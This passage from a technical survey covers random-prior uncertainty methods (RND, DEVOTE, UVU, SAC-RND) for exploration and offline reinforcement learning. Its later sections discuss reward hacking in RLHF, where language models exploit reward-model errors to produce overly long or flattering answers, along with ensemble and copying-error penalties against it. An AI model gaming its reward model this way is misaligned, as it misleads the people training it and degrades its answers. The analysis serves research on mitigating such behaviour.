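If the real reward is 0, the prior is 1.2 at the current step and −0.7 at the next, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $f$ trains on a reward of about −1.9. These random amounts would cancel along a path if learning were perfect, but in practice they act as noise, and errors in one target spread to others. DEVOTE therefore trains separate networks. One learns the ordinary value from the real rewards. A second, the corrector $c$, learns to output $-g$ on the visited states, so $c + g$ is the error of a predictor trained to copy a random prior. A third learns to predict how much of this error the agent will encounter in future steps.

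The remaining problem is that the places worth visiting change as the agent explores, and networks that have trained for a long time can lose the ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent explored one arm and then stalled, although the other arm was still new to it. Periodically mixing fresh random weights into the exploration networks prevented this.

DEVOTE builds on methods that sample value functions, but it is similar to RND because both spread the error of copying a random function backwards through a learned value. DEVOTE averages the absolute value of $c + g$ over several priors, adds the expected future errors, and uses the sum as a bonus on top of the ordinary value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe RND as a simple instance of the same idea.

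#### Does the uncertainty match the errors?

Diaz-Bone and colleagues isolated the effect of separate training by freezing a partly trained agent and learning only its value function. They compared the predicted values with the average returns of 16 runs from each of 120 test situations. On the pole task, separate training gave a higher correlation between uncertainty and value error than ordinary training at every length scale tested, and it distinguished unfamiliar states better. On a task with a running robot, the advantage held only for length scales of 2.5 and above. These correlations come from three seeds per setting, and the paper shows them only in plots.

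It does tabulate results from a related test on eight standard regression datasets and a synthetic Gaussian process task. Training left out the middle third of one input's range in each dataset. As in Ciosek and colleagues' method, the random priors were used only to estimate uncertainty. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar inputs from left-out ones with large prediction errors.

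| Source of uncertainty | AUROC (mean of eight datasets) | Correlation with error (mean of eight datasets) | Correlation with error (synthetic task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| ReLU random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Kernel priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Kernel priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

On real data, the kernel priors were the best at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but the bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the errors better. This fits the earlier prediction that random priors would detect missing data better than avoidable error, because the copying error doesn't depend on the labels. On the synthetic task, where the kernel matches the true function, the kernel priors did better on both measures. The errors for the real datasets are approximate, because a network trained on all the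 data stood in for the unknown true function.

#### Results on exploration tasks

DEVOTE visited more of the state space than the alternatives in two of three environments without rewards, and matched the best of them in the third. It also earned the most reward on two robot tasks whose easy rewards lead to a dead end. RND's results were inconsistent. It was the only alternative to solve a maze with a four-legged robot, but it failed in a spiral maze, and in a robot-arm task it explored less than the same agent without a bonus.

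DEVOTE had an advantage in these comparisons because Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose its length scale for each environment according to how well it explored there, while RND used an ordinary ReLU network as its target. DEVOTE explored best with $\ell = 1$ in the spiral maze and $\ell = 7.5$ with the running robot, and did much worse with other values.

In a 2026 experiment, Thompson sampling with random priors brought little benefit on a 50 × 50 grid, although Osband and colleagues had found it very effective in 2018 on the chain task, which the grid closely resembles. The smaller training budget may explain the difference. The 2026 experiment allowed 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, compared with up to 500,000 episodes in 2018. It also used a different learning algorithm and measured how many states the agent visited instead of whether it found the reward.

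### Bonuses for language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can end up repeating a few kinds of answer that already earn a reward. A novelty bonus is a possible remedy. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) adds an RND bonus to the reward of a network that writes molecules as text. RND doesn't need to compare each new molecule with a store of earlier ones, as the usual way to encourage variety does, because the predictor's weights summarise the molecules it was trained on. The paper cites earlier work in which the bonus made the generated molecules more diverse.

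*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses RND in training general language models of about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems. The random priors take the model's own hidden states as input, and each monitored layer has its own small predictor. The paper uses RND rather than other novelty bonuses in its main experiments because RND was "especially effective". It also compares its method with simply adding the bonus to the ordinary reward.

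Text can easily be novel without being useful, since almost any string of random words is unfamiliar. Computing the novelty bonus from the model's hidden states may help, because they discard some superficial differences in wording. But if the hidden states change as the model trains, an old solution could look new and receive the bonus again.

### What overestimated uncertainty costs

When an agent can gather data, overestimating uncertainty is usually a less serious error than underestimating it. An agent that overestimates its uncertainty about a state will visit that state and collect data that correct the estimate. However, it also spends time on states where it learns nothing useful.

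The reward lost to exploration can rise quickly as the uncertainty estimate grows. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, and the agent adds a bonus of $c/\sqrt{n}$ to the second action after $n$ tries. It stops trying that action once the bonus falls below 0.1, which takes 100 tries if $c = 1$ and 400 if $c = 2$. Doubling the uncertainty estimate therefore quadruples the wasted tries and raises the lost reward from 10 to 40. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, doubling the standard deviation of action B from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the chance of trying it from 16% to 31%.

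Overestimating uncertainty by the same amount everywhere does little harm if the bonus carries across episodes, because every option gains the same amount. Uneven overestimates are more harmful, particularly if more data don't remove them. If the predictor is too small to copy the prior in a complicated room, the agent will keep receiving a bonus for going there. Random static could have the same effect with RND if the predictor fails to generalise from one noisy frame to the next. The lower bound by Ciosek and colleagues doesn't prevent these overestimates, because it limits only how low the estimate can be.

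Burda and colleagues saw something similar in a trained agent. After collecting all the rewards it had learned to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these states remained rare in its experience because they are dangerous and hard to reach. The agent still received a novelty bonus for interacting with the skull long after it had nothing more to learn from it.

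Even an accurate novelty bonus can also waste effort, because a new state may be irrelevant to the choice of action. Suppose the reward is a linear function of ten inputs. If there is little noise, about ten well-chosen measurements are enough to estimate it. An agent that seeks out every unfamiliar combination has to cover the whole space, which has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ regions even if each input's range is only divided in half. Osband and colleagues use this argument against count bonuses. It applies to RND only if the random prior is more complicated than the reward. With a linear prior and a linear predictor, the copying error would vanish after ten independent measurements, and the agent would stop exploring at the right time. If the reward were not linear, the agent would stop far too early with the same prior.

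## Using the estimates to avoid unfamiliar actions

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, can't try an unfamiliar action to check its estimated value. It can subtract the uncertainty from the estimate, which makes unfamiliar actions less attractive. Suppose a delivery robot's records cover a corridor thoroughly and a loading dock hardly at all. The agent estimates that the corridor route is worth 5, with an uncertainty of 0, and that the dock route is worth 8, with an uncertainty of 2. If it multiplies the uncertainty by a weight α before subtracting it, the corridor still scores 5 and the dock scores 8 − 2α. With α = 1, the dock scores 6 and the agent chooses it, but when α is above 1.5, the dock scores less than 5 and the agent takes the corridor.

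Whether the larger weight is an improvement depends on the dock's true value, which can't be determined from the data. With a weight of 2, the agent earns 2 more points per trip than with the smaller weight if the dock is worth 3, and 2 fewer if it is worth 7. In the second case, the agent never learns that the dock was the better choice.

High estimates are suspect because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

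### Where to subtract the penalty

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, take a novelty bonus from the exploration literature and subtract it instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would have almost no effect, because the rewards belong to recorded actions, whose bonus is close to zero. The overestimates enter through the one-step training target, because the best next action may be missing from the data. The penalty therefore belongs on that action:

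$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl[\, Q(s',a') - \alpha\, b(s',a') \,\bigr] ,$$

where $b$ is the bonus.

Suppose a recorded step earned a reward of 1 and brought the robot to the junction between the corridor and the dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. Without a penalty, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Penalising the recorded step leaves the target at about 8.2. Penalising the next action with α = 2 makes the corridor the best choice, which lowers the target to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The doubtful estimate of 8 then no longer affects the values of earlier states.

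Rezaeifar and colleagues show that the two placements would produce the same behaviour if the agent could compute exact values for every state and action. They also connect the penalty to methods that keep an agent close to the system that collected the data. If the penalty has a very large weight, the agent chooses the action with the lowest bonus, so it imitates that system, including its mistakes.

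### Why random priors first seemed too weak

RND failed as the bonus in this study, although it was a natural choice. The data came from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. For a two-legged walker, Rezaeifar and colleagues found that the copying error on recorded actions was nearly the same as on random actions, actions shuffled between states, and recorded actions with added noise. They suggested that random networks extract meaningful features from images but perhaps not from the short lists of numbers that describe a robot.

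They instead used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each action and then tries to reconstruct it, with the reconstruction error as the penalty. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the agent averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks, compared with 52.3 for CQL, a leading method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty. On tasks with a robotic hand, the agent averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3.

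Nikulin and colleagues found that when the predictor was as deep as its prior, its error distinguished the walker's familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. But an agent that used this error as a penalty still scored below CQL. They traced the remaining problem to the *actor*, the network that chooses continuous actions such as motor forces. The actor learns by following the slope of the penalised value, so the penalty must be larger for unfamiliar actions and also have slopes that guide the actor towards familiar ones.

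A penalty can separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones perfectly and still fail to guide the actor to the familiar ones. Suppose an action is a single number, only 0 is familiar, and the copying errors at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 3, 2 and 4. Every unfamiliar action has a higher error than the familiar one, so the AUROC is perfect. But an actor that starts at 3 and reduces the error step by step stops at 2, because the error at 1 is higher.

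To check whether this happens in practice, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained the actor only to reduce the copying error while keeping some randomness. The actor should have learned to imitate the recorded actions. With most designs of the random prior, however, the copying error stayed well above its level on recorded actions, and the actor sometimes moved further from them.

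The designs differed in how the prior combines the state with the action. The simplest, *concatenation*, joins the two lists of numbers into one input. The design that worked best, *feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM), passes the action through the network and uses the state to rescale and shift the hidden units:

$$h \;\to\; m(s) \odot h + c(s) ,$$

where $h$ lists the hidden units, $m(s)$ and $c(s)$ are functions of the state, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. With a FiLM prior, the actor did learn to imitate the data. On a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the slopes were noisy under concatenation but pointed smoothly towards the familiar actions under FiLM.

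This evidence is purely experimental, and a design that needs more computation, in which the state multiplies the action in every layer, worked about as well. The predictor's design also mattered, since changing how it combined its inputs raised the average score from 67.3 to 99.9 in a preliminary comparison on six datasets. The conservatism guarantee can't help with this choice, because it sets a lower bound on the expected error at each input but doesn't constrain the slope between inputs.

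### Scores and costs against ensembles

The resulting agent, SAC-RND, adds the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Nikulin and colleagues report an average of 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 85.7 for the best ensemble method, RORL. But RORL has results for only 15 of the datasets, and the other three are easy for SAC-RND, so the table averages the published scores over the 15 datasets that all the methods share. AntMaze is a harder set of tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

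| Method | Source of caution | Locomotion (15 datasets) | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND | One random prior | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| SAC-N | Up to 500 value networks | 82.5 | no result |
| EDAC | Up to 50 value networks | 82.9 | no result |
| RORL | Up to 20 value networks | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG | Ensemble of value networks | no result | 83.6 |
| CQL | Lower values for unfamiliar actions | 70.2 | 50.6 |

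SAC-RND matches two of the ensembles and clearly beats CQL, but the best ensemble scores higher in each column. Its AntMaze results are also unstable. On one maze, SAC-RND averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 over four training runs.

Random priors save a lot of training time compared with the largest ensembles, but almost none compared with an ensemble of ten value networks. A million training updates took 19.6 minutes with SAC-RND, 20.5 minutes with an ensemble of ten, 29.7 minutes with twenty and about seven hours with 500.

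The need to tune the penalty weight is a more serious weakness. Nikulin and colleagues chose a separate weight for each dataset, and the best values on the locomotion tasks ranged from 0.1 to 25. They chose these weights by running the trained agents in the simulator, which a truly offline user can't do. They estimate that satisfactory results require testing at least five candidate policies. Rezaeifar and colleagues used one pair of weights for all locomotion datasets, which is a harder task. The two papers' averages aren't directly comparable, because the papers differ in how they chose weights and in their algorithms and datasets.

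*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) trains the predictor on several random networks instead of one and reports higher average scores with less variation between runs. Some of this improvement depends on which baseline score is used. On the one-legged hopper task with data from random actions, the paper reports 32.7 for the new method and 19.6 for SAC-RND, a figure taken from another study. Nikulin and colleagues had reported 31.3 for SAC-RND on that task.

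### From unfamiliar inputs to uncertain returns

Copying error measures whether a single state and action are familiar, but an agent also needs to know whether its plan leads somewhere unfamiliar later. For example, the records may contain the first two steps of a route a thousand times but never the third, an untried turn. RND then gives the agent almost no warning at the start of the route.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, extend copying error to the whole route. Their method (UVU) treats the output of a random network $g$ as if it were a value function and works out which rewards would produce it:

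$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a') ,$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take next. A second network $u$ then learns values from these artificial rewards in the usual way, one step at a time, with its own estimate of what follows. The uncertainty is the squared difference between $u$ and $g$.

If the data cover everything the policy will do, $u$ can recover $g$ and the difference between them disappears. If the policy leaves the data, $u$ is trained on targets that include its own uncorrected estimates for untried actions. Suppose the untried turn has $g = 2$ and $u = 1$, the familiar step before it has $g = 0.5$, and the discount factor is 0.9. The artificial reward for the familiar step is 0.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3, so $u$ learns −1.3 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. This differs from $g$ by 0.9, the discounted error of the untried turn. One step earlier, the difference is 0.81.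 Uncertainty about the untried turn therefore carries back to the steps before it, which would not happen with the one-step training that Osband and colleagues analysed.

The estimate also depends on the policy. For a policy that avoids the untried turn, the same early steps would have almost no uncertainty. UVU takes a description of the policy or task as an extra input, so one network can evaluate many policies or tasks.

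#### What the theory adds

Zanger and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to prove that, for very wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks. This is the value-learning counterpart of the equivalence they proved for ordinary RND in 2026.

For a fixed policy, the lower-bound argument of Ciosek and colleagues also seems to apply here, because $u$ depends on $g$ only through the artificial rewards. The full squared error should then be, on average, at least the posterior variance of a Gaussian process conditioned on those rewards.

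The equivalence assumes that one-step value learning converges. Unlike ordinary regression, it can diverge, especially offline. Zanger and colleagues note that the data and the network's design can both prevent convergence.

#### A test in a grid world

Their experiment used a grid with four coloured doors, where the agent had to open the door of a given colour. The data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject some colours, and it then received a task with one of the remaining colours. It did well if it rejected the colours for which its learned policy would depart from the data. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest grids.

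| Method of rejecting tasks | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior for future uncertainty | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Plain RND did worse than rejecting tasks at random. Most combinations of task and grid appeared in the data, including those where the recorded policy failed, so novelty at the first step did not predict what would happen later. UVU trained only one network but matched the ensemble of 35 within the margins of error. The ensembles had randomized prior functions, so they were a strong baseline.

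The theory also explains why three networks were too few. A variance estimated from three networks has a relative spread of 100%, compared with 24% for 35 networks. The test was small, however, and used the uncertainty only to reject tasks. It doesn't show how well UVU would work as a penalty during training, or whether actors with continuous actions could reduce UVU's uncertainty estimate any more easily than RND's error.

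### Uncertain reward models for language models

Language-model training has a similar problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model is trained on only a limited set of answers, so the language model tends to find unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called *reward hacking*, and it typically produces answers that are too long or too flattering. The usual safeguard is a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original language model, which keeps the answers from changing too much.

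#### Penalties from ensembles

Most work on reward-model uncertainty uses ensembles. Suppose four reward models all give answer A a score of 3, but give answer B scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1. B has the higher average, 4 to 3. *Worst-case* scoring uses the lowest score, so A ranks higher, 3 to 1. A third rule subtracts λ times the sample variance from the average. The variance is 4 for B and 0 for A, so A ranks higher under this rule when λ exceeds 0.25.

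Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards and pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr] .$$

It approaches the average for large β and the lowest score for small β. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version as a default for small ensembles. The table applies both versions to answer B.

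| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| Average minus variance/(2β) | 3.80 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With β = 0.5, the approximation falls below 1, the lowest score from the four models. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that this is too pessimistic. They also use the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on changing the language model, which they call a simplification, so the default λ of 1/(2β) depends on a convention. Their paper has no experiments. A parallel derivation from Bayesian inference gives the opposite sign, so that uncertainty *raises* the reward. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't imply pessimism, which comes from wanting protection against errors.

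*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which conservative rules for combining reward models' scores substantially reduced reward hacking. But no rule for combining scores helps if all the models make the same mistake. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members started from the same language model. Members with a shared starting point can agree without evidence, like the ensembles trained on constant labels.

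Other methods use different sources of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human raters. Rater disagreement is aleatoric, so the method could also discourage good answers to questions on which people's tastes differ. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses no ensemble, but a reward model that outputs a distribution for each answer. Training subtracts a penalty based on how that distribution compares with those of recent answers.

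#### Random priors do worse than trained features

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests copying error directly in *best-of-N* selection, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The test used a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As N grew, accuracy with the reward model alone rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, because more answers gave more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

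Yu and colleagues train a predictor on typical answers to copy a hidden layer of the reward model, then subtract its copying error from the reward. They also tried a random network as the target, and the table compares the two targets at 512 answers. When the error has a weight of 1, the method ignores the reward model's score.

| Weight of the copying error | Reward-model features | Random prior |
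|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random priors recovered some of the lost accuracy, but trained features recovered far more. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to reflect meaning. This fits the success of Römer and colleagues, who put a robot's trained image encoder in front of their random prior. However, the conservatism guarantee doesn't apply when trained features are the target, because a hidden layer of a trained reward model isn't a random draw from a prior.

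Smaller predictors also worked better. The best reached 82.2% at 512 answers with a copying error of 0.242, while the full-sized ones reached at most 80.2% with errors of 0.127. Larger predictors apparently copied the features of unusual answers too, the same problem Nikulin and colleagues had with robots.

The results on harder problems suggest that part of the benefit comes from preferring ordinary answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 22.1% with copying error alone and 11.0% with both. The reward model was so misleading that ignoring it worked best. Yu and colleagues also describe a wrong answer that received a high reward but had a high copying error, probably because it ignored the required format. Penalizing odd formatting helps in this test, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in a normal-looking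 answer.

This experiment only selects among finished answers. Training a language model against the penalty is a harder test, because the model could learn to write answers that exploit errors in the reward model and the predictor at once.

### Does caution make an agent safe?

With random priors, a conservative uncertainty estimate doesn't guarantee that the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value, so an agent that maximises the penalised value can still do much worse than expected. The estimate is conservative relative to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, and it isn't in the units of the reward. Tuning its weight between 0.1 and 25, as Nikulin and colleagues do, may give a good agent, but it doesn't make the penalised value a bound on anything in particular.

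Searching over many actions makes even a correctly scaled penalty less reliable. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5, and every unfamiliar action is worth 0 but has an estimate with a normal error of standard deviation 1. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations, an unfamiliar action looks better than the familiar one only when its error exceeds 2.5, which happens 0.6% of the time. With ten unfamiliar actions, the chance that at least one looks better is 6%. With 1,000 independent ones, it is 99.8%, and keeping it to 5% would require a penalty of about 3.4 standard deviations. Estimates for similar actions usually have similar errors, so there are effectively fewer independent errors than actions, but a policy in training can search through far more than 1,000 actions.

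The reward may also leave out the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends on parcels delivered and time taken, but not on near misses with pedestrians. A reckless turn that appears in the records every day then has a high value and a copying error near zero, so an uncertainty penalty would not discourage it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as making decisions with a misspecified model. The reward model can fit the observed preferences well and still be a poor target for optimisation.

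A larger penalty can also rule out good options, as the dock worth 7 showed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that worst-case scoring can hurt performance for this reason. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that keeps the selected answers close to the language model's usual ones. That method prevents accuracy from falling as N grows, but it also rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

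More caution may not be safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively offline engaged in more reward hacking when training continued online. The study used three small reward models both to provide the reward and to measure uncertainty. It made the language models conservative by keeping them close to a reference model, rather than by subtracting an uncertainty estimate, so the result is only indirect evidence about random priors. It does contradict the assumption that a model that starts out cautious stays cautious under further training.

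Subtracting uncertainty affects only the ranking of the available actions. If the robot enters a building it has never seen and every action has an uncertainty of 2, the penalty lowers every value equally, and the robot chooses the same action it would have chosen without the penalty. To make it stop or call a person, its designers need a separate threshold on the uncertainty, like the alarm that Römer and colleagues calibrated on successful runs.
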